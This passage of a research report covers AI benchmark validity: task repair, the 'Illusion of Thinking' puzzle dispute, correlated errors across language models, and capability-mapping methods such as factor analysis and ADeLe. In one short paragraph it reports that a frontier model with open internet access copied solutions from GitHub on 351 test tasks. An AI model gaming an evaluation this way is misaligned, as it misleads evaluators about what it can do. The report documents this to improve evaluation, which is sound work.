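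After the repairs, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks. It failed four, so the all-fail set can contain at most four tasks. The score may be slightly too high, because the team used the failures of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 to decide which tasks to examine. This process removes tasks that particular models fail, which is the opposite of adversarial filtering.

The team guarded against this by checking whether someone could succeed from the instructions alone. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, followed each revised instruction and wrote a solution. The team accepted the revision only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

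Fixing a test can also reveal failures that were previously counted as successes. An earlier version of the test allowed open internet access, and a frontier model copied solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 tasks. When the team blocked the site, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A different argument about broken tasks began in June 2025, when Apple researchers concluded in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle becomes complex enough. The researchers tested models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles whose size they could increase. The models had to write out every move without tools, and one wrong move counted as a failure.

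Most of the dispute concerns two of the puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there.

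Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi fell to near zero at around eight disks, which take 255 moves to solve. On River Crossing, the models mostly failed starting at three pairs, which take only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues also found that models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed. They suggested that current methods might be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

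Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, so every model was bound to fail them however well it reasoned. A boat with three seats can take at most five pairs across, but the study used it for six or more.

Lawsen's other main objection was about output limits. At roughly ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for about 6,400 moves. That is enough for a 12-disk solution, which takes 4,095 moves, but not for a 13-disk solution, which takes 8,191. Scores on the largest puzzles were therefore meaningless. But the models' accuracy had already collapsed at about eight disks, where the solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen argued that models chose to cut long answers short, and reported that several could write a program to solve the 15-disk puzzle. That evidence came from a small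 number of trials, and it tests a different ability, because the program is a standard textbook exercise.

The Decoder later reported that Lawsen meant the comment, which Claude largely wrote, as a joke and that it contained many errors. Its point about impossible puzzles is still correct because it follows from a mathematical result that anyone can check.

In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also replied that with eight disks, the first wrong move usually came around move 40 or 50, long before the model could have run out of space. They had withheld tools to measure reasoning rather than the ability to run a known program.

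This answers the claim about output limits well, but a sudden collapse is still weak evidence of a barrier to reasoning. A model that makes each move correctly 99% of the time will finish a five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, in 73% of attempts, but an eight-disk puzzle in only 8%. Accumulated small errors could therefore produce much the same curve. They can't explain failures on an 11-move River Crossing puzzle, which are the stronger part of Apple's evidence.

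Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long, but the model still struggled at around eight disks. On River Crossing, it solved the small puzzles with a two-seat boat, including the three-pair version that the models Apple tested had failed to solve, so not every reasoning model of the time shared that failure.

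The number of moves is a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is. Gemini also took 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat, but the solution can repeat one simple pattern in which two pairs cross and one pair returns. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and three seats, where far fewer sequences work.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that by November 2025 a system built from language models had solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, making over a million moves without an error. The failures at eight disks were real for single models writing out moves without tools. But they did not show whether a larger system built from such models would fail, which is what someone deciding whether to use that system would need to know.

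### Evidence to report with an all-fail task

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish the evidence behind a hard task along with its pass rate. Their list covers the reference solution, the empty submission, the environment, the verifier and the point at which agents failed. The programming and puzzle disputes suggest some additions. Before calling a task universally hard, a report should supply:

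1. The names of the models, the date, the harness and tools, the limits on time and output, and the number of attempts by each model.
2. Proof that the task has a solution within those limits. For an agent's task, this means several successful runs of the reference solution in the same environment. For a puzzle, it means a solution to every version in the test.
3. Evidence that the verifier is fair. An empty submission and a deliberately wrong one should both fail. A correct solution by someone who has seen only the instructions should pass.
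4. The reasons for the failures, including how many attempts ended in a timeout, a crash or a refusal, and how many reached the part that was supposed to be hard.
5. Results with a longer time limit and a different harness, at least for the best models.
6. Results on several variants of the task, if the claim is about a capability and not just one item.
7. A separate count of undecided tasks, so that missing evidence doesn't count as difficulty.

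Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed attempts on the repaired Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended because time ran out. If every model fails a task with a one-hour limit, some of them may still complete it easily when given three hours.

The reference and empty runs are quick, so an evaluator can do them for every task and have people review only the tasks that pass. Human review takes longer but is practical for a short list. The 23 engineers who worked on SWE-Bench Pro V2 spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours each. At that rate, one person could review the 78 certified tasks in Terminal-Bench 3 in about a month.

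## Whether shared failures come from hard tasks or similar models

When every model fails a valid test item, the item may be hard for anyone, or the models may be so alike that they all make the same mistake. If the item is hard, users must wait for better models or do the work another way. If the models are too alike, a system with different training data or a different design might already succeed.

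### Why unrelated models can fail together

Suppose six models each get 30% of 1,000 items wrong. If all the items are equally hard and the models make mistakes independently, the chance that all six miss a given item is 0.3⁶, so on average they would all miss about 0.7 items. An evaluator who found 100 such items might conclude that the models share a flaw.

But items usually differ in difficulty. Suppose each model has a 90% chance of missing each of 200 hard items and a 15% chance of missing each of the other 800. The average error rate is still 30%, but all six models now miss about 106 of the same items (200 × 0.9⁶). The only thing these models have in common is which items are hard for them.

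A shared flaw can produce the same number of all-fail items. Suppose the items are equally hard, but all six models learned from the same web pages, and those pages are wrong about the subject of 106 items. The models all miss those items, and each independently misses 21.7% of the rest. Each model's error rate is again 30%, and the all-fail set still has about 106 items.

| | Equal items, independent models | 200 hard items | Shared false beliefs |
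|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each model | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Items that any two models both miss | 90 | 180 | 148 |
| Correlation between two models' errors | 0 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Items that all six miss | 0.7 | 106 | 106 |

The correlation is 0 when one model's mistakes give no clue to another's, and 1 when the two always fail on the same items.

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. They hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program, on the assumption that the versions would rarely fail together. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 independently written programs and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would allow. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains the result with a formula from Eckhardt and Lee. If f and g are the chances that two programs fail on a given input, then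 across all inputs

P(both fail) = E[f] × E[g] + Cov(f, g).

E[f] and E[g] are the average failure rates. The covariance, Cov(f, g), is positive when inputs that are hard for one program tend to be hard for the other. In the example with 200 hard items, the first term and the covariance are both 0.09, so the two models both miss 180 items instead of 90.

Task difficulty may not fully explain shared failures even among the human programmers, since people with similar training make similar mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) mentions ambiguous or incomplete instructions as another cause, since they can mislead every team in the same way.

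### Evidence that models make the same mistakes

Comparing models' wrong answers can help separate the effects of hard tasks from those of similar models. Difficulty can explain why two models both get a question wrong, but it less easily explains why they choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

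More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes. The team's statistical analysis of the first dataset estimated that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both missed. Coming from the same company raised that rate by only about two percentage points.

Models can make the same mistakes without being alike, for at least two reasons. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Some official answers may also be wrong, in which case accurate models will agree on the right answer and the test will count it as a shared mistake. If 3% of the official answers are wrong and an accurate model is marked wrong on 10% of questions, up to 30% of its "mistakes" could be correct answers that other accurate models also give. This could partly explain why accurate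 models seem to make the same mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure adjusts for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

For example, on questions with two options, two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of questions by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The full version also uses the probability each model assigns to each option. But the expected agreement is calculated as if all questions were equally hard, so κ would be above zero for the unrelated models in the example with 200 hard items.

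Forecasting studies seem to show even stronger similarity. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that the three models act as a "single oracle with noise".

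That conclusion is too strong, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Forecasters who know nothing might guess at random around 50%, typically varying by 10 percentage points. If half the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of 0.96 even though their guesses are unrelated. The human range also comes from earlier research, not from the same 568 questions, so it may not be comparable.

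Models can guess too high or too low on questions that ask for a rough number, such as how many piano tuners work in a city, so their errors provide a different kind of evidence. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares 105 pairs of small models on such questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods that give less weight to extreme values. The models tended to miss in the same direction, whereas difficulty alone could just as easily have scattered their estimates on both sides of the answer. Wrong official answers were not the main cause, because removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers barely changed the result. The models may have learned from similar text, or the wording of the questions may have misled them all, but the data don't show which.

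The best evidence that similarity between models matters comes from Tieman and Markou (2026), *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They measured how alike 38 models are without using test questions. Each model answered 100 open-ended prompts, and they compressed pairs of answers together, as in a zip file. Compressing two answers together saves more space if their structure is similar. They repeated the process with the characters shuffled to remove the effects of length and the mix of characters.

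Models whose writing was less alike shared fewer wrong answers on ten separate tests. The correlation between difference in writing and shared wrong answers averaged −0.22 after allowing for the models' accuracy and how similar their answers were in meaning. Tieman and Markou also used the other 36 models to estimate how often wrong answers to each question coincide, which helps to allow for wrong options that many models choose. Difficulty can make every pair of models fail together, but it doesn't readily explain why unrelated writing samples predict which pairs do so most. The effect is small, though, and accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation between pairs.

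### Counting the items that every model misses

Most of these studies compare models in pairs, which can't establish how many items every model fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that sets of three or more models can have the same error rates and pairwise correlations but different numbers of such items. The invented models show a related problem, since both cases have 106 items that every model fails even though the correlation is 0.43 in one and 0.28 in the other.

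Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model missed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%). A standard statistical method that used the correlations between every pair of models predicted only about eight such problems. The excess suggests that a small set of problems is too hard for models of every kind, but with only 17 cases, the true share of problems that all models miss could be from 3% to 8%.

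The format of a question also affects whether models share failures. Chen found no question that every model missed in a set of 130 multiple-choice science questions. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions and asked for written answers, there were ten (12.7%) that every model missed. The scientific content hadn't changed, so clues from the options or lucky guesses had probably hidden these shared failures.

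Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tried to separate the effect of task difficulty from that of model similarity by using disagreement among people as a measure of difficulty. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair of sentences, and the majority label counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such pair.

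Kohli converts the average correlation between k models' errors, φ, into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. Kohli then grouped the items by how much people had disagreed about them. This grouping explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would achieve, or 13.5% with finer groups.

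The remainder is weaker evidence of similarity than it appears, because an item can be easy for people and hard for models of many different designs. Nine of the unrelated models in the example with 200 hard items would have a correlation of 0.43, so they would count as only 2.0 effective votes. Kohli's simulated panels of ten people had 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. Each simulated person's vote was drawn independently from the labels for that item, so differences between items alone reduced ten votes to about five effective ones.

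### What item response theory adds

Evaluators can try to estimate difficulty from the models' own results. *Item response theory* is a statistical method that places the ability of models and the difficulty of items on one scale. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, use this version:

P(Yᵢⱼ = 1) = σ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

- Yᵢⱼ is 1 if model j answers item i correctly and 0 if it doesn't.
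- θⱼ is the ability of model j.
- dᵢ sets how hard item i is. Because the formula adds it, a higher value means an easier item.
- aᵢ is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones.
- σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Jo and colleagues use the cumulative normal curve, which gives 50% for a total of zero.

For example, if an item has a = 1 and d = −1, models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 have success chances of 16%, 50% and 84%. An item with a = 2 and d = −2 separates the same three models more sharply, with chances of 2%, 50% and 98%.

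After estimating the models' abilities and the items' difficulty, an evaluator subtracts each predicted probability of success from the actual result to get a residual. If a model has a predicted 84% chance of success on an item and fails it, the residual is −0.84. If two models' residuals rise and fall together across many items, the models are more alike than these estimates would predict.

Jo and colleagues applied this method to the two collections of multiple-choice results that Kim and colleagues had used. When they assumed that all items were equally hard, the models' residuals had strong positive correlations. When they accounted for differences in difficulty, the correlations shrank substantially, and some became slightly negative. Much of the apparent similarity between models could therefore come from some items being harder than others.

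But each item's difficulty is estimated from the models' failures, so the results depend on which models are included. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no similarity between them. As they added other companies' models, the OpenAI models began to look alike. If every model in a set makes the same mistake, the item is rated as hard. Researchers can tell that the mistake is specific to one group only if the set also includes models that answer the item correctly.

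The team confirmed this with simpler programs that predict people's incomes. They trained 40 *random forests*, which each combine many decision trees, and found no unusual similarity when they analysed these alone. The similarity appeared after they added other kinds of program to the analysis.

Jo and colleagues' first theorem shows that this problem goes beyond one formula, because differences between items can explain any pattern of shared success and failure if "difficulty" can be complicated enough. Six models can produce 64 patterns of right and wrong answers to an item (2⁶). An evaluator could invent 64 types of item, one for each pattern, so that all six models always fail items of the first type, only the first five fail items of the second type, and so on. An item's type would then determine each model's result, leaving no similarity to explain. The 106 items about false web pages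 would become another type of hard item.

Right-or-wrong scores alone therefore can't show whether shared failures come from hard tasks or similar models. An evaluator has to decide which differences between items count as difficulty, and has to base that decision on something other than a good fit to the data. Jo and colleagues recommend choosing a varied set of models and items, repeating the analysis under several reasonable definitions of difficulty, and investigating any conflicts between the results.

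In one of their two datasets, this revealed some real similarity. When they allowed for two abilities instead of one, the models formed two clusters that corresponded more closely to who had developed the models than to which subjects the models were good at. In the other dataset, they could not tell whether the models were independent or too alike for the method to detect the similarity.

Other studies also find some evidence of both causes. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) compares the common-sense questions that 12 models failed and concludes that the models' ability and training background both affected which failures they shared. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), adjusting for each question's average difficulty lowered the correlations within one group of models only from 0.90 to 0.84. But the study has only 62 questions, and a question's average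 difficulty depends on the models tested.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The simplest way to extend a comparison of models is to test people on the same items. If most people solve an item that every model fails, as happened with many ActiveVision puzzles, the item isn't hard for everyone. That result doesn't reveal what the models have in common, which may be training data, a design or a way of processing images. *The Shared Word* (2026) compares people and models item by item on Dutch word puzzles and finds that familiar answers made puzzles easier for both, which suggests a source of difficulty that doesn't depend on how language models work.

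Testing systems with a different design can help show whether a shared failure comes from the task or from the models. If a specialised vision program solves a picture puzzle that every language model fails, the picture contains enough information for a machine to solve it, and the failure probably comes from something the language models share. If the specialised program also fails, the puzzle may be hard for machines in general, although that program could have a weakness of its own. Adding another company's language model to the test is less informative because it may have learned from much of the same public text.

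Evaluators can also change details that shouldn't matter. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the answer options in a test of 24 models. Beyond overall skill, the largest pattern in their errors followed the option letters instead of the questions, and it depended on one small model that preferred certain letters. Very little other structure remained. Without the rotation, an evaluator might have mistaken this letter preference for a gap in knowledge.

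Retraining would be the most direct test. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish failures due to chance during training from failures due to missing data. If a failure is due to chance, retraining on the same data will sometimes fix it. If the data contain no examples of a certain kind, every model trained on them may fail the same way, and only new data will help.

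Models trained on the same data may all fail on a rare type of case because the data contains no examples of it. If one case in 1,000 belongs to that type, a random sample of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing none (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 cases. To test for such a gap, a developer could train several small models on the same data and several more on separate data. Failures that disappear only with separate data would point to a gap in the original data rather than an impossible task. This is practical for small models, but training a frontier model several times would be extremely expensive, so researchers may have to rely on indirect evidence for the models people use.

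### Why a second model is a weak check

Many companies use one model to check another's work. Here the cause of shared failures matters less, because the second model misses the mistake whether the task is hard or the two models are alike. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models will both accept a false claim:

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

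Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the models accept 10% and 5% of false claims and err independently, both will accept only 0.5%. If the first model shares every mistake the second makes, both will accept 5%, and the first will catch none of the second's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.3, both will accept about 2.5%, so the first will catch about half of the second's mistakes.

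Using models from different families did little to reduce shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, reading each one's judgment from its internal activity instead of its written answer. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 versus 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% versus 9.8%). With a second method of reading the models' judgments, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families (8.9% versus 8.4%). A company choosing a checker should therefore first measure its accuracy on the relevant work, and not assume that a model from a different family will catch more mistakes.

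Adding more models has limits too. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, and the panel was never much more accurate than its best member. In Tieman and Markou's study, choosing models for their differences was a useful gain but left most of the wrong majorities in place. Groups of five varied models reached a wrong majority on 11.4% of questions, compared with 12.7% for other equally accurate groups.

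Shared errors also distort scores when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overrates models less accurate than itself because it accepts wrong answers it would also have given. It underrates more accurate models because it may reject their correct answers. In one case from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge had ranked them in the wrong order.

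Users can detect some shared mistakes without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether one number is larger or smaller than another. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. In the models' written answers, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted, after the team corrected for a tendency to say yes. The check can't detect an error when a model consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. To catch that error, a user needs a source of evidence outside the models, such as a measurement, a trusted record or a person who knows the subject.

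### When many employers use similar models

Shared errors can also affect people who have no say in which model is used. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 employers used different language models to rank the same applicants for the same kind of job. Each employer interviewed its top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% (0.75²⁰) expected if the rankings had been unrelated and 75% if they had been identical.

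Some of the 20% of applicants the models rejected may have been unsuitable for the job. As with test items, the models may agree because of something real about the applicant or because they share a mistake. An employer would need independent evidence of how well people do the job to tell the difference.

Similar rankings also have some benefits. In another simulation, Kim and colleagues limited each employer to one hire. When all employers used the same model, the applicants who found jobs tended to get employers they preferred, because the most popular applicants had several offers to choose from. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that using one algorithm everywhere is less harmful than critics suppose. It points out that a single system could combine several algorithms and do at least as well as employers using them separately. But if every algorithm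 in the combination underrates the same good applicant, the combined system will probably do so too, and that applicant will have no other employer to try.

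## Mapping a shared frontier from many models' scores

Someone planning new work for a model needs to know which abilities the work requires and whether any model has enough of each, so a list of failed items is of limited use to them. Evaluators can try to find this out from a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each test. They have two main ways to turn the table into a map. In *factor analysis*, they look for tests whose scores rise and fall together, then infer a few underlying abilities from the pattern. In *demand rating*, they start with a fixed list of capabilities and rate how much of each one an item requires.

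### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities, plus a remainder:

yᵢⱼ = λⱼ₁fᵢ₁ + λⱼ₂fᵢ₂ + … + eᵢⱼ.

- yᵢⱼ is model i's score on test j, in standard deviations above or below the average model.
- fᵢ₁ and fᵢ₂ are the model's levels on the first two hidden abilities, or *factors*.
- λⱼ₁ and λⱼ₂ are the test's *loadings*, which set how much it depends on each factor.
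- eᵢⱼ is whatever the factors don't explain, such as the effect of an odd answer format.

Suppose a test has loadings of 0.8 on the first factor and 0.3 on the second. A model one standard deviation above average on the first factor and half a standard deviation below average on the second should score 0.65 standard deviations above average on the test (0.8 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.5).

Nobody can observe the factors or the loadings, so analysts estimate them from the correlations between tests. If the factors are independent, the correlation between two tests should equal the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor. If the first test has loadings of 0.8 and 0.3 and a second has loadings of 0.5 and 0.7, their correlation should be 0.61 (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7). A program searches for the loadings that best reproduce all the observed correlations. The analyst then names each factor after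 the tests with the highest loadings on it.

### Three attempts to count the factors

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) both analyse the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that stopped taking entries in March 2025. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) builds its own table of model scores, which also includes closed models.

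| Study | Models | Tests | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6, analysed question by question | 1 general, 6 specific to a test |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 parts of one test, BIG-Bench Hard | 5 |

Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures. They preferred one in which each answer depends on a general ability and a second factor specific to the test. They measured its predictions by *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The preferred structure scored 0.95 on answers they had held back, compared with 0.90 for a general factor alone, so most of the predictive accuracy comes from one broad ability.

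The number seven results partly from the team's decision to assign one specific factor to each test in advance. Six unrelated factors, one per test, also reached an AUC of 0.95, though they fitted the correlations between tests less well. Some of the more flexible structures still fitted well after the team randomly shuffled the questions between tests. A test's name therefore only partly indicates which abilities the test measures.

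Ranking models by the general factor also changed which ones came out on top. After Hardy and colleagues adjusted for influences such as who had submitted each model, only one of the roughly 40 models in the leaderboard's top 1% was still in the top 1% for general ability. The order of the whole list changed much less, but the change at the top is a problem for mapping a frontier, which depends on the few highest scores.

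Maimon and colleagues chose their eight factors using two rules of thumb, one being that the factors should explain 85% of the variation in scores. From a new model's results on 12 tasks, they could reconstruct its scores on all 44 with an average squared error of 0.095. Always predicting an average score would give an error of about 1. But when they built the factors from 48 older models and applied them to newer ones, the error rose from 0.10 to between 0.32 and 0.42. They suggest that newer models are moving within the same set of abilities, but the larger error could also mean that the old factors are missing something.

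The names of some of the eight factors are also weakly supported. Two language models proposed the names, including "social and ethical judgment". The task most closely tied to that factor has a loading of only 0.38, which means the factor explains about 14% of the variation in that task's scores (the square of the loading).

In Kearns' first analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variation that the 19 parts had in common. Kearns argues that this factor reflects model size rather than a real ability, but size accounted for only 47% of the differences between models on it. Kearns then reshaped the scores to allow for lucky guesses and uneven progress, and added each model's size to the analysis. No single factor dominated after that, and the three largest explained 41%, 36% and 14%. However, reshaping the scores without adding size gave almost the same split, so the dominant factor may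 have come more from the shape of the scores than from model size.

Kearns also used the weaker models' scores to predict the best models' scores on a part of the test left out of the analysis. Mapping a frontier requires similar predictions. The average error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an earlier method and 3.561 for predictions from size alone. The improvement over the earlier method was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single part of the test.

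These results are good evidence that scores on different tests share a broad common component. We can't reliably infer an exact number of abilities from them, because the count depends on the tests, the models and the analyst's rules for when to stop counting.

### One number for each model

If one broad ability explains so much, an evaluator might reasonably give each model a single number. Epoch AI did this in late 2025 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses item response theory to combine results from many tests. This puts models on the same scale even if they took different tests.

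The ADeLe Team, which developed a rival method based on demand rating, objects that the index has only one dimension and that its scale depends on which models and tests are in the collection. Such an index is useful for tracking overall progress and comparing models quickly, but it can't identify a shared weakness, because strengths elsewhere can offset it in the total.

### Why a shared failure leaves no factor

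The ADeLe Team's main objection to factor analysis is that it detects only abilities on which models differ. This matters even more when mapping a shared frontier, because an ability that nearly every model lacks causes almost no differences in scores and so doesn't appear as a factor. An ability that nearly every model has is missed for the same reason.

Suppose six models all score 0% on a test of loop counting. Because the scores don't vary, their correlation with scores on other tests is undefined, and the analyst has to drop the test. If the scores run from 0% to 2%, the analyst can keep the test, but standardising the scores makes a few lucky answers look as large as real differences on other tests. Item response theory has a similar problem. When every model fails an item, the simplest version of the method fits best if the item is infinitely hard, so the results can't show whether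 the item is just beyond the best model or far beyond it.

The team also argues that factor analysis needs a stable population and a wide variety of tests. The structure of human abilities changes little from decade to decade, but the set of leading AI models changes every few months. Earlier analyses found one, two or three factors, and the team takes this disagreement as a sign that the method is unreliable for AI.

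It adds that models can't have just one to three abilities and also be "jagged", meaning strong at some tasks and surprisingly weak at similar ones. This part of the argument is weaker, because even if a few factors explain most of the variation in scores, the remaining variation can still contain large and important gaps. Factor analysis is a reasonable way to find redundant tests or estimate missing scores, but not to find what every model lacks.

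### Rating what each item demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025; published in *Nature* in 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues chose the capabilities before looking at any scores. Their method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), has 18 scales. Eleven are for cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five are for branches of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual an item is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5+, for level 5 or above.

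For example, one classic puzzle asks where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. It might rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning. The method then works as follows:

1. A language model reads each item alongside a written guide to each scale, which describes every level and gives examples. It rated 16,108 items on 18 scales, giving 289,944 ratings.
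2. The model under test attempts the items.
3. For each scale, the evaluators plot the model's success rate against the demand level and summarise the curve as an ability level. The 18 levels form the model's capability profile.
4. The evaluators can also train a program on the ratings and results to predict whether the model will succeed on a new item.

The volume scale, which measures the amount of work in an item, shows why several scales are better than one. Suppose a model gets a simple addition right 95% of the time. If an item requires ten correct additions, the model will pass about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). From a single difficulty score, a reader might conclude that the model is poor at arithmetic. ADeLe would rate the item higher on volume but leave its quantitative level unchanged.

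A model's profile doesn't depend on how other models did. If every model fails the level 5 items for logical reasoning, the chart still shows level 5, with a success rate of zero. An ability that all models lack is therefore visible, as long as the list includes a scale for it.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 15 models, including GPT-4o and o1. According to the ADeLe Team, the AUC for new items from familiar tasks ranged from 0.775 to 0.882 across models. For tasks the predictor had never seen, it ranged from 0.732 to 0.851 and averaged about 0.80. These figures are lower than the 0.95 from Hardy and colleagues, but predicting results on unfamiliar tasks is harder than predicting more answers from the same six tests.

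A predictor with an AUC of 0.80 will rank a randomly chosen success below a randomly chosen failure about one time in five. That is good enough to help choose between models for a large batch of work, but not to approve a single important task without a trial. AUC measures only ranking, so a predictor with a high AUC may still be poorly calibrated.

The ADeLe Team also used the ratings to check whether 14 existing tests measure the capabilities they are said to measure. The best match was 40%, and nine tests scored zero. A test can score zero because it covers too narrow a range of levels, so it may still be useful, but a zero is a good reason not to name a capability after the test's title.

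### Profiles for workplace tasks

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues adapted this approach to choosing AI for jobs in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (August 2026). They used GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash to rate 19,535 items from 22 text-based tests on 18 capabilities, each on a scale from 0 to 5, and averaged the results. They then dropped two capabilities because the two models' ratings differed too much, and merged the other 16 into eight groups of capabilities that tended to occur in the same items.

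The basic quantity is the *margin*, a system's capability minus the item's demand:

mₖ = cₖ − Dₖ.

Here cₖ is the system's level on capability k and Dₖ is the level the item demands. Both are on a logarithmic scale, so each extra level multiplies the demand by about 2.7. A capability the item doesn't need doesn't affect the calculation.

Most items need several capabilities, so the team had to decide how far a strength can make up for a weakness. They combined the K margins using a "soft minimum", which gives most weight to the smallest:

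z = α − ln[(e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + … ) / K].

The chance of success is then 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and α is a constant that all the systems share. Suppose α is zero and an item needs two capabilities, with margins of 2 and −1. Averaging the margins would give a 62% chance of success, and using only the lower one would give 27%. The soft minimum gives 41%.

In practice, the evaluators know which items a system passed and what each item demanded, and must infer the system's capability levels. They start with a broad range of plausible levels, then use Bayes' rule to give more weight to those that would make the observed results likely. This gives a range for each capability, which is wider when the items provide less evidence. The team tested the method on 20 simulated systems whose true levels it knew, and the correlations between true and estimated levels ranged from 0.76 to 0.92. But the simulated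 systems followed the same formula that the team used to analyse them, so the test doesn't establish that real models follow it.

Prunty and colleagues then profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the strongest, and none of the six is a frontier model today.

| Capability | Items that need it | Average accuracy on those items | Average estimated level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (facts and meanings) | 99% | 59.0% | 5.59 |
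| Social cognition | 42% | 65.2% | 4.08 |
| Language | 100% | 58.8% | 4.02 |
| Information integration and control | 100% | 58.8% | 3.70 |
| Episodic memory | 50% | 56.0% | 3.23 |
| Action planning and simulation | 94% | 57.3% | 1.99 |
| Instrumental reasoning (causes and uses of objects) | 92% | 56.8% | 1.22 |
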